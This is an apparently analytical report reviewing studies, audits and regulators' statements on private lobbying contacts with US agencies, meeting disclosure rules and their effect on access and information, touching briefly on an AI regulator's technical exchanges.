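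The price evidence has other problems. Investors could already see most of the meeting logs, so in an efficient market prices should have reflected any expected benefit before the announcement. Prices may also have risen because a rule was less harsh than investors had feared. On the other hand, comparing competitors can make lobbying look less valuable than it is, because a company that doesn't meet with regulators can benefit from a concession its competitor wins. PayPal and American Express tried to persuade the Federal Reserve that its debit-card rule should not cover networks like theirs. The agency left such networks out, which also helped LevelUp, a smaller rival.

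The finding that meetings have more effect than comments is weaker than it appears. Libgober measured the effect of meetings when the rule was proposed and the effect of comments when it became final, by which point investors had less left to learn. When he included early meetings, later meetings and comments in one analysis of the final rules, he could not distinguish the effect of any of them from chance.

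Libgober advises caution in reading his results as causal. They are good evidence that early access and private gain are correlated, and the meetings plausibly produced some of the gain. They don't provide a reliable estimate of what a meeting is worth. They also don't prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a rule that makes shareholders richer may still be good for the public. For example, leaving PayPal out of the debit-card rule may have increased competition with Visa and Mastercard.

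### Meetings at the White House budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews important rules for the president before most agencies can issue them. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) conducts most of these reviews and will meet any group that asks. In the 1980s critics complained that companies were using the reviews to weaken rules in secret. President Clinton responded in 1993 with an order that made OMB log its meetings with outsiders and put their written communications on the public record.

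Industry continued to use the meetings more than anyone else. The Center for Progressive Reform, the advocacy group that published *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, had reported in 2011 that 65% of participants represented regulated industries and 12% represented public-interest groups. It also found that rules discussed at meetings were 29% more likely to change. But OMB records both a corrected comma and a rewritten section as a "change", so its records give little indication of how much a rule changed.

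Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, solved this problem with plagiarism-detection software. They calculated the percentage of text that differed between the version an agency sent to OMB and the final rule. Because they looked only at the last review, after the agency had dealt with public comments, they could be fairly confident that the changes happened at OMB.

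Outsiders lobbied on only 126 of the 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. The typical rule of these 126 changed by 11%, and one changed by 86%. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more.

In one case, drug companies lobbied OMB about a rule on inhalers containing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One document included a request for more time before the rule applied to a common asthma drug, and the final version gave the drug an extra year. No public-interest group had lobbied on the rule. This sequence suggests that the lobbying influenced the rule, though the agency or OMB may have had its own reasons for the delay.

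Haeder and Yackee report that unopposed lobbying by public-interest groups did not have the same association with change. Their estimate for these groups was larger than the one for industry, at about 5 points per meeting, but it was so imprecise that the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −1 and 11. It was imprecise because public-interest groups lobbied unopposed only a handful of times, as the two researchers wrote in *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020). The data show that industry often had OMB's attention to itself, but not that OMB would have treated other groups worse.

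The software also measures how much a rule changed, not whether it became weaker. Controversial rules may attract more lobbying and more revisions even if the lobbying has no effect. Haeder and Yackee controlled for each rule's length and economic importance, the politics of the agency that wrote it and the number of earlier OMB reviews, but they still describe their result as an association that may or may not be causal.

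### The missing comparison

Industry kept most of the access at the FCC, the financial regulators and OMB even though the meetings were disclosed. This is not surprising, because disclosure does not give a consumer group more staff or a better grasp of derivatives. At the Federal Reserve and OMB, industry's access was also associated with outcomes companies might want.

These studies can't show whether disclosure has an effect, because all of them examine agencies that were already disclosing. Without the logs, the imbalance might have been worse, or companies might have made bolder requests. There are usually no records of contacts from before a disclosure rule took effect, because the rule creates the records.

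A proper test would compare similar agencies with and without a rule. State utility commissions would suit this test because they all do much the same job, their decisions about prices and profits are public, and their rules on private contacts differ. In 2013 a New York state commission, quoted in PULP Network's *NY PSC Ex Parte Communication Practices* (2013), found that only New York and Massachusetts had no statute controlling such contacts in utility regulation. It said the other states' rules differed mainly in when the restrictions began. Legal Planet's *How to Erode Public Confidence in Regulatory Decisions* (2015) introduced a study that found California's rules out of line with those of most similar agencies.

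Lawyers have compared the wording of these rules, as Strumwasser and colleagues did for California and six other states. But no study published through 2026 appears to have tested whether states with stricter rules get different decisions. *Potential Responsiveness in the Bureaucracy* (Gormley, Hoadley and Williams, 1983), a study of 12 states, found that commissioners' priorities were closer to those of utility executives than to those of government consumer advocates. It did not examine what rules on private contacts achieved.

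Studies of US states have tested other safeguards against industry influence. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) studied the public consumer advocates that 33 states have created to argue against utilities in rate cases. In states with an advocate, the return on equity (the profit on shareholders' investment) that commissions allowed utilities was on average 0.45 percentage points lower. Van Orden's *Power Play* (2023) examined what happened after the 2005 repeal of a federal law made it legal for electric utilities to give money to political campaigns in 30 states. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's summary, utilities there gave about $45,000 more a year, and regulators authorized about $4 million more in annual returns.

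A similar study of ex parte rules would compare allowed returns before and after a state changed its rule. Suppose a state bans private contacts in rate cases and the average return it allows then falls from 10.5% to 10.0%. If the average in similar states without a ban falls from 10.4% to 10.1% over the same years, about 0.3 points of the drop would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 0.2 points would be the estimated effect of the ban. Only two states lacked a statute in 2013, so the researcher would have to rely mostly on the dates when other states adopted or tightened theirs. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Ex Parte Statutes and Rules* (2016), which collects the states' texts, would be a useful starting point.

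The hardest part would be separating the rule's effects from those of the events that prompted it. States often change their rules after a scandal, as California did in 2016, when angry customers and new commissioners might have led to tougher decisions under any rule. The researcher would also need to know whether people obeyed the rule, since PG&E's executives lobbied over the choice of judge despite a ban. Officials' calendars might help, because they can show meetings held before a disclosure rule existed. If the utility's return falls too far, it may put off pipeline repairs, so the study would have to track safety and reliability as well as prices.

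## What surveys, interviews and audits show

Meeting logs show only the contacts an agency records, and they seldom show what anyone said. To learn more, researchers and government auditors have questioned lobbyists and officials and read agencies' internal papers. They have learned about conversations that no log covers, but the accounts may be slanted because the people who know most about a private meeting usually have an interest in how others see it.

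### Lobbying before there is a proposal

Most disclosure duties start when an agency publishes a proposed rule, but its staff may have been talking to companies for months by then. Yackee, a political scientist, examined this earlier period in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012). She later co-wrote the study of lobbying at the White House budget office.

People who lobby an agency before it drafts a rule are hard to find because agencies seldom have to list them. Yackee therefore chose rules that began with an advance notice, in which an agency describes a problem, asks questions and invites written comments before it drafts a proposal. She assumed that people who lobbied in private would also send a comment, so that their interest was on record if the rule ended up in court, and she used the commenters as her list of people to ask.

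Yackee's sample contained 19 rules from seven transportation agencies, on subjects such as bridge inspections, school bus safety and the safety information carmakers must give the government. The agencies finished or abandoned all 19 between 2002 and 2005. The agencies received 619 early comments on these rules, from which she drew a sample of 230. Her team telephoned the commenters in late 2006 and early 2007, and 133 agreed to take part.

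Of the 126 who answered the question about private contacts, 49 (39%) said they had communicated with officials about the rule outside their written comment. Most of the 49 had met officials face to face, and 25 thought the contact had a moderate to large effect on the rule.

Lobbyists may overrate their own influence, so Yackee also measured success without relying on their opinion. Doctoral students compared each advance notice with the document that followed, either a proposed rule or an announcement that the agency was dropping the idea. They scored the change as +1 if the agency had moved towards more government involvement, −1 if towards less, and 0 if neither. They scored each comment the same way, based on what the writer wanted. If the two scores matched, Yackee counted the commenter as successful.

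Suppose an advance notice suggests requiring new equipment on trucks. A trucking company objects, which scores −1. The agency then drops the requirement from its proposal, which also scores −1, so the company has succeeded. A safety group that wanted a stricter requirement scores +1 and has failed. In the real sample, 91 of the 133 people succeeded, and 68 of those 91 had wanted less regulation.

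Yackee then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome vary with other factors. She controlled for whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether the White House budget office had reviewed the proposal. The odds of success were about 3.4 times as high for people who had a private contact as for those who did not (the coefficient was 1.219, and e^1.219 ≈ 3.4).

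Without a private contact, the estimated chance of success was 58%, which gives odds of 0.58 ÷ 0.42, or 1.38. With a contact, the odds and the chance become:

1.38 × 3.4 ≈ 4.7

4.7 ÷ (1 + 4.7) ≈ 0.82, or 82%

The difference is statistically significant but imprecise. Given Yackee's standard error, the odds could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 8.4 times as high. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the commenters were responding to only 19 rules. The association remained after she controlled for other lobbying tactics, the commenters' age and education, and the complexity of the rule.

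This result relies on the lobbyists' word only for whether a contact took place, and people have less reason to invent a meeting than to exaggerate its effect. But some lobbyists were recalling events several years old, and those who had succeeded may have remembered their conversations better. The question also covered any communication about the rule, so some may have reported contacts made after the proposal. The sample excluded anyone who lobbied in private without sending a comment.

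A more serious difficulty is that people with private contacts were also 52% more likely than the rest to give officials data or scientific studies, and 62% more likely to suggest wording for the rule. Officials may have followed their advice because it was well informed, and might have done the same if it had arrived by post. Officials may also have been more willing to talk to people they already agreed with. The scoring records only the direction of a change, so the study can't show how much anyone gained.

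The findings do not show simple industry capture either. Government officials, mostly from state transportation departments, made up 39% of those reporting private contacts. Businesses made up 31%, and campaign groups, academics, unions and others another 31%. Businesses also rated the influence of their contacts lowest, at 1.8 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for government officials, though businesses may have more reason to understate their influence.

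Private contacts may matter most when an agency decides not to regulate. The agencies in the study withdrew seven of the 19 rules, six apparently without publishing a proposal. Among the 41 people who had commented on withdrawn rules, a private contact was associated with a rise in the chance of success from 43% to 84%, compared with a rise from 64% to 82% for finished rules. Yackee treats this comparison as only suggestive because the groups are small. If it is right, any disclosure duty that starts with a proposal has a weakness, because it never takes effect when lobbyists persuade an agency to drop an idea before proposing it.

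### The case for leaving early contacts alone

In Recommendation 2014-4, ACUS, the federal adviser on agency procedure, opposed restricting private contacts in this early period. It argued that early conversations can help an agency gather essential information, draft a better proposal and build consensus. It also thought early conversations were less likely than later ones to give some groups an unfair advantage or to leave officials relying on information nobody else could check. ACUS's *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking* (2025), a short guide for agencies and the public, repeats the advice.

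ACUS based its recommendation on several decades of agencies' experience with different procedures. It did not compare the decisions of agencies that restrict early contacts with those of agencies that don't. The recommendation is therefore better evidence of what agencies find workable than of how early contacts affect rules.

The argument is persuasive when an agency later publishes a proposal that everyone can criticize. It is weaker if the agency drops the idea or if the proposal has already settled the main choices. Yackee points out that courts often object when a final rule goes beyond the scope of the proposal, so whoever shapes the proposal also limits what later commenters can achieve. This fits Libgober's finding that the largest gains in share prices were associated with early meetings.

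ACUS objects to restricting early contacts but not to publicizing them. Its recommendation allows agencies to disclose them in the introduction to a proposed rule or in the docket once it opens. The 1995 Clinton memorandum against such restrictions made an exception for rules that require "simple disclosure" of a meeting's time, place, purpose and participants. An agency could therefore log contacts from the beginning without going against either document. ACUS leaves the choice to each agency, though, and officials are least likely to disclose meetings that would embarrass them.

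The Department of Transportation has gone a little further. Under its policy, the introduction to a proposal should discuss any early contact that is one of the reasons for the proposal, according to *FCC Management* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. This would tell the public about some of the conversations that shape new rules, but not about those that persuade the department to propose nothing.

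ACUS also advises agencies on how to be fair after they propose a rule. Officials who cannot meet everyone who asks should consider holding a public meeting. If they privately receive significant new information after comments have closed and want to rely on it, they should disclose it and consider reopening the comment period. An agency may let lobbyists write the summaries of their own meetings, as the FCC does, but ACUS says the agency remains responsible for adequate disclosure.

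### Advance word of a vote

FCC officials told GAO that "timing is everything" for people trying to persuade the agency. In 2007 the chairman's office told FCC staff about three weeks before each public meeting which rules the commissioners would vote on. The public learned this only one week before the meeting, when the ban on lobbying about those rules began. Anyone who found out early had up to two weeks to meet commissioners before the ban.

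In GAO's *FCC Should Take Steps to Ensure Equal Access to Rulemaking Information* (2007), nine of 12 outside participants in FCC rulemakings said they knew what was coming to a vote well before the public did. They said they heard it from staff in the FCC's bureaus and commissioners' offices, who were not supposed to reveal the internal list of items coming to a vote. One participant, who represented a large organization, said FCC staff called to share the information. The other three could not find out. Those without advance information generally represented consumer and public-interest groups.

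The FCC officials GAO interviewed said they did not release this information, and twelve participants are too few to show how common the leaks were. Still, the nine had little to gain from telling auditors about an advantage that depended on FCC staff breaking the rules, so their accounts deserve some weight. A trade newspaper, citing unnamed FCC sources, had also reported that a rule on cable boxes would soon go to the commissioners.

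GAO's auditors read the dockets of four completed rulemakings and found no evidence of prohibited contact in the week before a vote. But officials were telling some outsiders about upcoming votes, and lobbyists could benefit from these leaks without breaking the FCC's ex parte rules, which deal mainly with what outsiders tell officials. A count of meetings might show a rush of visits in the weeks before a vote, but not that some people stayed away because they did not know the vote was coming.

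GAO recommended that the FCC prevent such leaks and decide how to respond when they happened. The FCC chose to publish the information instead. In November 2007 it told Congress that it would start listing the rules that commissioners were considering outside public meetings. In April 2008 it announced that it would publish the topics for each public meeting three weeks ahead. GAO accepted that this met the intent of its recommendation. The solution was sensible because a leaked list gives little advantage once everyone has it, and it did not require anyone to talk to the FCC less. But a small group may still lack the staff to use the extra two weeks.

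The auditors also checked the summaries that lobbyists had filed after private meetings. Most of the hundreds in the four dockets appeared to comply with the rules. One, about cable boxes, left out which organization had attended and what it had discussed. Another included new information from a research report but not the report itself. Some summaries in three of the dockets did not describe the discussion and only referred to comments already filed, which may have been enough to comply. Some regular participants told GAO that these brief notices did not bother them, because they already knew who the others were and what they would argue. A few said they did not have the time or resources to follow every docket, so such notices did not help them.

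When GAO returned to the subject in 2009, participants complained that vague summaries made it hard to know what they had to answer. The FCC checked whether a summary was adequate only if somebody complained, which happened about once a month. People in the FCC's 2011 proceeding cited only one or two complaints a year, although the two figures may cover different kinds of complaint. One organization from outside Washington also told GAO that the FCC had cancelled meetings at the last minute, after the organization's representatives had already travelled there, which a log of meetings would not show.

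Even a prompt summary of a private communication can come too late for the public to respond before a vote. The day before the FCC planned to vote on the merger of the telephone companies AT&T and BellSouth, conditions for the merger were proposed in a private communication. The summary reached the docket on the day of the vote. The chairman postponed the vote to let the public comment, but only after other commissioners had complained.

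FCC officials considered private meetings an important source of information. The agency generally did not conduct its own studies when writing rules, and relied on outside parties to submit evidence and criticize one another's. An official in the general counsel's office told GAO that the meetings helped the FCC focus on particular issues and find weaknesses in the arguments it had received. This is a good reason to hold the meetings, but the FCC's reliance on outside criticism makes vague summaries of them more harmful, since opponents cannot criticize evidence they have not seen.

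### Visits to the NRC's managers

In 2015 NRC staff decided that two nuclear plants needed a "backfit", a change the agency requires at a plant it has already licensed. The plants' licence holder appealed. The director of the NRC's reactor office upheld the staff's decision, but a second review panel disagreed. In September 2016 the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff manager, followed the panel's recommendation and overturned the decision.

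People then learned through freedom of information requests that the company's executives had visited NRC headquarters many times during the appeal. Some of these visits were drop-in meetings, in which participants are not supposed to discuss pending decisions. Critics inside and outside the agency worried that the executives had used these meetings to discuss the appeal.

The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later examined whether the rules for private meetings with industry were strong enough to protect the staff's independence. *Audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Drop-In Meeting Policies and Procedures* (2022) gives the 2016 reversal as an example of why people were concerned, but does not establish what the executives discussed. The audit covers meetings from 2018 to 2021, so its findings do not show whether the managers who handled the appeal acted properly.

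The auditors read more than 300 briefing packages that staff had prepared for commissioners and senior headquarters managers before drop-in meetings and site visits. The packages showed who was coming and what they or the staff wanted to raise. The auditors identified the most frequent visitors that had business before the NRC or had announced plans to apply for a licence. They listed the topics and dates of these visits and compared them, month by month, with the public record of the NRC's actions, including licensing decisions, hearings, commissioners' orders, inspection findings and penalties. When they could not answer a question from that record, they searched the agency's internal files.

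The auditors found no pattern suggesting that favourable decisions routinely followed frequent visits to the NRC's top leaders. This is reassuring, because the auditors could see internal papers that outside researchers seldom get. But a briefing package shows what people planned to discuss, not what they said. A search for patterns could also miss a single important favour, or a penalty that the NRC quietly decided not to impose. The audit also reports no comparison between frequent visitors and similar companies that visited less often, as Libgober made for banks.

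The auditors could not do this analysis below the top level because the NRC did not keep thorough records of drop-in meetings and other informal contacts with lower-ranking managers. One staff member saw a potential problem in how easily companies could reach these middle managers, who might have less experience preparing for informal private conversations.

In interviews with 29 managers and staff, the managers mostly described the benefits of drop-in meetings. They said they learned about companies' business prospects, which helped them plan budgets, and about forthcoming applications and plant shutdowns that would need inspectors. Regional managers said it was useful to know a plant's executives before having to ask them blunt questions after an unplanned shutdown. Most of this is plausible, though an agency could also get much of the planning information in writing.

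The staff were more doubtful about drop-in meetings. About 15 described how they prepared for them, and those who wrote the briefings were concerned that so much depended on each manager's judgement. They generally trusted their current senior managers, but some said they would trust different people less without better guidance. These staff thought the NRC could regulate well without the meetings, even if managers lost some useful information.

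Staff who had watched a drop-in meeting, or whose managers regularly told them about the meetings afterwards, were more confident. But practice varied between offices, and some staff whose work directly concerned the visiting company heard nothing. Managers said they sometimes left technical staff out to keep a meeting small, or because someone might react defensively to a visitor's comment. The second reason is worrying, because an engineer who disputes a company's account may be the person a manager needs to hear.

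The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended that the agency:

- publish a description of the purposes and benefits of drop-in meetings and the controls on them
- write guidance on consistently informing technical staff before and after each meeting
- write guidance on consistently including staff as observers, as part of their training
- train all managers in the new guidance

These would help NRC staff notice an improper conversation, but none would require a public log or summary of the meetings, so an outsider would still have to file a freedom of information request to find out who had visited.

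The NRC generally agreed with the four recommendations. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2023) reports that by July 2023 the agency had drafted guidance on informing staff and including observers. It had not completed any of the recommendations but planned to complete all four by the end of September. In November 2025, the Office still listed two as open, the public description and the training for managers, both with the 2023 target date.

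### What regulators said about the logs

A few months after Dodd-Frank became law, reporters asked financial regulators about their newly published meeting logs. Elisse Walter, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said, "The meetings recently have been like the meetings we have always had" (*Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists' efforts to shape it*, Los Angeles Times, November 2010).

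Walter could compare meetings before and after disclosure began, which studies of the logs could not do. If she was right, publishing the logs had neither discouraged lobbyists from coming nor changed how they behaved. But this was one official's impression after about four months, when few members of the public seemed to have noticed the logs. Lobbyists might have become more careful once journalists and campaigners started using the logs. Walter also saw only the people who came to her, so she could not know whether others had stayed away.

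The newspaper counted at least 510 meetings between four agencies and lobbyists for 325 organizations. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said he had seen the same law firm three times in two weeks. Each time it made the same case for a different financial company, and by the third meeting his attention was "dwindling". He said he wanted practical advice on making the law work and had little interest in arguments the companies had already lost in Congress.

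A log would record those three visits as three meetings, but Chilton's account suggests that he heard the same argument each time and that repeating it may have done the companies little good. But a regulator who says he was bored may still have been influenced, and officials have a reason to describe themselves as hard to persuade. Robert Pickel, who represented a trade association for derivatives dealers, said that regulators with so many rules to write could be expected to seek out companies. Industry officials told the Los Angeles Times that regulators had asked for several of the meetings, which could change how a reader interprets a long list of visits.

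People who attend meetings can report leaks, repeated arguments and unlogged calls, but they are much less able to judge the overall balance of access. The Sunlight Foundation counted Dodd-Frank meetings and found how far those with financial companies outnumbered those with reform groups, which no single lobbyist or official could have known from experience.

The two kinds of evidence are most useful when researchers can check one against the other. Yackee warns that dockets may omit contacts and suggests that future studies survey officials as well as the people who lobby them. If both sides remembered a meeting missing from the agency's log, researchers would have direct evidence that the log was incomplete. With enough such cases, they could estimate how many contacts the published counts miss.

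## Does disclosure deter useful exchange?

Companies and officials often warn that disclosure rules will have a chilling effect, meaning that people will stop passing on useful information because they fear publicity or punishment. The warning can mean that people will say less to the regulator, that they will say the same things where the rules do not apply, or that they will keep talking in the same place but choose their words more carefully.

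A company that expects its contacts to be disclosed may say less, which deprives the regulator of information. It may instead move the conversation to an unrecorded channel, where the regulator still hears it but opponents and the public do not. It may also speak more carefully, which can help if it checks its figures first, but can do harm if it withholds a tentative concern that would have proved right.

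### Do people say less?

Some of the best evidence on what companies fear comes from lobbying at the FCC. De Figueiredo and Tiller's *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying* (2000) collected every private presentation that the agency's Secretary reported in January and February 1998. Removing contacts by government bodies and incomplete entries left 823 contacts on 101 issues. The study counted each official a company contacted separately, so one meeting could produce several contacts.

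A telecommunications lawyer and a current or former FCC official then rated each issue from 1 to 5 on a series of statements, two of which concerned sensitive information. One was that lobbying through a trade association would force a company to reveal such information to the other members, who are its competitors. The other was that lobbying independently would force the company to reveal sensitive information that would become public.

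Large companies responded to the risk of leaks inside a trade association by lobbying the FCC on their own. With each extra point on that rating, the chance that their lobbying on an issue involved no trade association rose by 24 percentage points. They also made fewer contacts overall, though this result is only weakly significant.

Each extra point was associated with a fall in small companies' contacts to about a quarter of the previous number (the coefficient was −1.33, and e^−1.33 ≈ 0.26). The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 60%. A likely explanation is that many small companies cannot afford their own lobbyist, so if they don't trust the association, they have no other way to be heard.

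The risk that secrets would become public had no such effect. Small companies actually made more contacts on issues where this risk was high (a coefficient of 0.75, also only weakly significant). The two ratings usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.81, so it is hard to separate their effects. For an issue that scored one point higher on both, the estimates imply:

e^(−1.33 + 0.75) = e^(−0.58) ≈ 0.56

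That is a drop of about 44% in small companies' contacts, much less than the first coefficient suggests when taken alone.

De Figueiredo and Tiller's study shows that companies feared leaks, mainly to competitors, but it does not measure the effect of the FCC's requirement that they file a notice. The requirement covered every private presentation in the sample, so the study had no exempt ones to compare them with. The data also omit some contacts, because companies did not yet have to report every one, although De Figueiredo and Tiller believed they did.

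The finding probably applies well to technical exchange, because engineers' conversations with a regulator often contain many trade secrets. It suggests that a company will care more about who can read the confidential details than about whether the public knows a meeting took place.

### What a ban cost the railway regulator

The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates the rates and mergers of American freight railways, has tried both a ban and disclosure. Its predecessor, the Interstate Commerce Commission, banned private contacts during informal rulemaking in 1977, when the courts were most suspicious of them. The ban remained for decades after the courts had become less suspicious, and the Board first waived it in 2015.

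The first waiver concerned a proposal to make railways report performance data. Board staff met railways and their customers, wrote the summaries themselves and generally put them in the docket within 14 days. In its later proposal to end the ban (Federal Register, 2017), the Board said the meetings had let people directly answer its questions about whether parts of the plan were feasible and useful. After the meetings and a round of written comments, the Board significantly revised the plan.

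The Board's account suggests that the main drawback of the ban was that the Board lost the chance to ask follow-up questions. Written comments told it what people wanted, but it could not easily probe their data or find out why a requirement would be hard to meet. The ban also left people unsure whether they could still talk to the Board when it asked for general views on a subject before proposing anything.

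Both sides of the industry praised the meetings. According to the Surface Transportation Board's *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (2018), the railway BNSF thought the meetings had led to reporting rules better suited to how railways operate. The National Grain and Feed Association, whose members ship by rail, said it had been able to explain its needs and answer questions more effectively. BNSF's approval could mean that the Board had learned something or that it had given in to the railways, but the shippers' approval makes the second explanation less likely.

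The 2018 rule replaced the ban with a disclosure requirement. Before the Board publishes a proposal, anyone may talk to it privately, and nobody has to report the conversation. Once the proposal is out, people may meet Board members until 20 days before the deadline for reply comments. As at the FCC, they must submit a detailed summary of each meeting within two business days, with a public version if some of it is confidential. The Board can send back a vague summary, and it posts an adequate one within five days of receiving it. Outsiders can see the confidential version only under a protective order.

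Disclosure requires little paperwork. In the case about performance data, the summaries ran from two to six pages, and nearly half were two pages long. In a second case, about giving customers access to competing railways, they ran from one to four pages.

The Western Coal Traffic League, a group of coal shippers, still objected that shippers often lack the time and money for private meetings, and that people would suspect secret deals unless the Board filmed the meetings and published the recordings. The Board answered that people could take part by telephone or video and that written summaries were enough to keep the process fair.

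Eight years later, the Surface Transportation Board's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2026) reported that the disclosure procedures "have worked well", but that Board members struggled to fit in all the meetings because people tended to request them in the short gap between the deadline for first comments and the cutoff for meetings.

In 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked for more meetings, including direct meetings with staff, under the same disclosure requirements. That request, which prompted this notice, is better evidence than the Board's verdict on its own rule, because companies seriously deterred by the summaries would be unlikely to ask for more meetings that require them. But these meetings were about proposed rules, where a railroad has a strong reason to argue its case. An engineer who could volunteer bad news about the company's own equipment has much less to gain, so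 the Board's experience is weak evidence of whether a published summary would keep that engineer quiet.

### Do people say it elsewhere?

Large companies lobbying the FCC left their trade associations and sent their own lobbyists when they feared leaks. Those contacts still appeared in the FCC's records. The greater worry is that people will switch to forms of contact that leave no record.

The open-meeting rules of the *Government in the Sunshine Act*, which cover agencies headed by a board or commission, may be an example of disclosure deterring useful exchange. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2014), ACUS urged these agencies to explain how they mainly conduct business and to describe the substantive matters they settle outside open meetings. This advice suggests that boards decide some important matters out of public view, as in the votes on circulation that Michael Marcus described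 at the FCC.

This shows that important business takes place outside open meetings, but not how much of it moved there because of the law. Boards might circulate papers anyway, because it is quicker than arranging a meeting. Moreover, the law governs conversations among officials. Its record is a reason not to make an AI regulator's technical staff hold all their discussions in public, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that lets them meet a company privately and publish a summary.

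A disclosure rule can also change when people speak. If the Surface Transportation Board allowed meetings after the last written comments, a company could leave its best argument out of its public filing and present it in person when nobody had time to reply. The Freight Rail Customer Alliance, which represents shippers, expects well-funded companies to do this. The Board strongly discourages this and has suggested allowing extra time for written replies.

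Secrecy can discourage people too. When the Board proposed to leave early conversations unrecorded, the railways' association and the coal shippers, who usually oppose each other, both objected. They argued that people would put less effort into public comments if the Board might reject those comments because of something it had heard in private. The Board thought this unlikely and pointed to a case in which it had received 25 comments after informal meetings. The number is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the comments were as detailed as they would otherwise have been.

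### Why publishing advice differs from publishing results

In 2005, the economist Andrea Prat developed a theory of how openness can make expert advice worse. In Prat's theory, an expert's best way to look competent is to be right if outsiders see only the results of a decision, but if they can see what the expert did or recommended, the expert may be tempted to give the advice that competent people usually give, even when the evidence points the other way.

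Here is an invented example. A recession occurs in 30% of years. Half of all forecasters are experts who are always right, and the other half do no better than tossing a coin. Forecasters don't know which kind they are. If 100 of each kind make an honest forecast, we would expect:

| | Predict a recession | Predict no recession |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30, all right | 70, all right |
| Others | 50, of whom 15 are right | 50, of whom 35 are right |

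Suppose one forecaster sees signs of a recession. Of the 80 forecasters who predict one, 45 are right (56%), so reporting the signs is useful. But only 30 of those 80 are experts (38%), compared with 70 of the 120 who predict no recession (58%). If outsiders see the forecast before anyone knows the result, the forecaster will look more competent by keeping quiet about the signs.

If outsiders learn only whether each forecast was right, this temptation disappears. Experts make 100 of the 150 right forecasts (67%) and none of the wrong ones. The forecaster now has the best chance of looking like an expert by predicting a recession, because that forecast is most likely to be right.

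Other economists have described an opposite, helpful effect. People who expect others to examine their work have a reason to prepare better. Economists call this the discipline effect, and the temptation to agree with everyone else the conformity effect. A transparency rule can produce both at once.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve's transcripts came out

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided an unusual chance to observe these effects. Its staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, when the Committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in 1995 it formally extended this policy to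 future meetings.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In a 2008 study, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared the debates before and after the discovery and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. In a summary quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008), they wrote that transparency had "deadened the debate".

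Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to count words and identify topics in the transcripts. They compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, using only the 19 members serving at the time of the change. They also looked separately at the discussion of the economy, in which members present views they have prepared over several weeks, and the discussion of interest rates, in which the chairman states a preference first and the others respond with less chance to prepare.

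| Average change per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% | −16% |
| Questions | −3% | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

All four changes in the discussion of interest rates are statistically significant. In the discussion of the economy, only the rise in numbers is clearly significant. Members seem to have started giving longer, better-prepared speeches and questioning one another less.

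These averages could have other causes. The economy changed over the eight years, and after 1993 the staff lightly edited the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and his colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so a newcomer has more reputation to win or lose. If concern for reputation caused the change, newcomers should have changed more than veterans in the same meetings, whatever was happening in the economy.

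The newcomers did change more. Relative to the veterans, they cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics than before when discussing the economy, which suggests better preparation. When discussing interest rates, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent, which suggests conformity.

To see which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured how often other members later took up the topics a speaker had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. The economists conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence shows only that colleagues found more to discuss in what newcomers said, not that the committee set better interest rates.

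Members could also have moved their frank conversations out of the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman used to visit the Washington-based governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain his thinking. But the results were stronger for the presidents of the regional banks alone, who work in other cities and had fewer chances for such talks, so private conversations probably don't explain the change.

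### Which features do the harm

The Surface Transportation Board's experience applies fairly directly to technical exchange, since the performance-data case depended on what railways could measure and report. A flat ban is the rule most likely to lose information, because it stops useful conversations along with improper ones. In a contested case, fairness may justify that loss. The Board decided in 2026 to keep its ban on private contacts in major railway mergers, partly because summaries of the contacts might not fully protect public confidence. A 2006 review of FERC's rules and practices by Richard Pierce, a professor of administrative law, is a further source on that agency's ban in contested cases. FERC lists the review on its website.

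Verbatim records change what people say, as the Federal Reserve's meetings show. Their effect on a technical meeting depends on what is being discussed. An engineer reading out test results has little reason to say anything different for a transcript, and may check the numbers more carefully. But a transcript could easily discourage an engineer from guessing why a test failed, which is more like a committee member thinking aloud. Company staff also have an employer's secrets and legal position to protect, which central bankers do not, so the loss could be greater than at the Federal Reserve.

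The case against immediate release rests more on theory than on measurement. In Prat's account, publishing advice is most dangerous before anyone knows whether it was right, so waiting for the results should help. But none of these studies compared a short delay with a long one, and Federal Reserve committee members changed how they spoke even though the public would not read the transcripts for five years. So delay alone is unlikely to make people comfortable with a full transcript. It may be more useful for protecting technical details that lose their commercial value over time.

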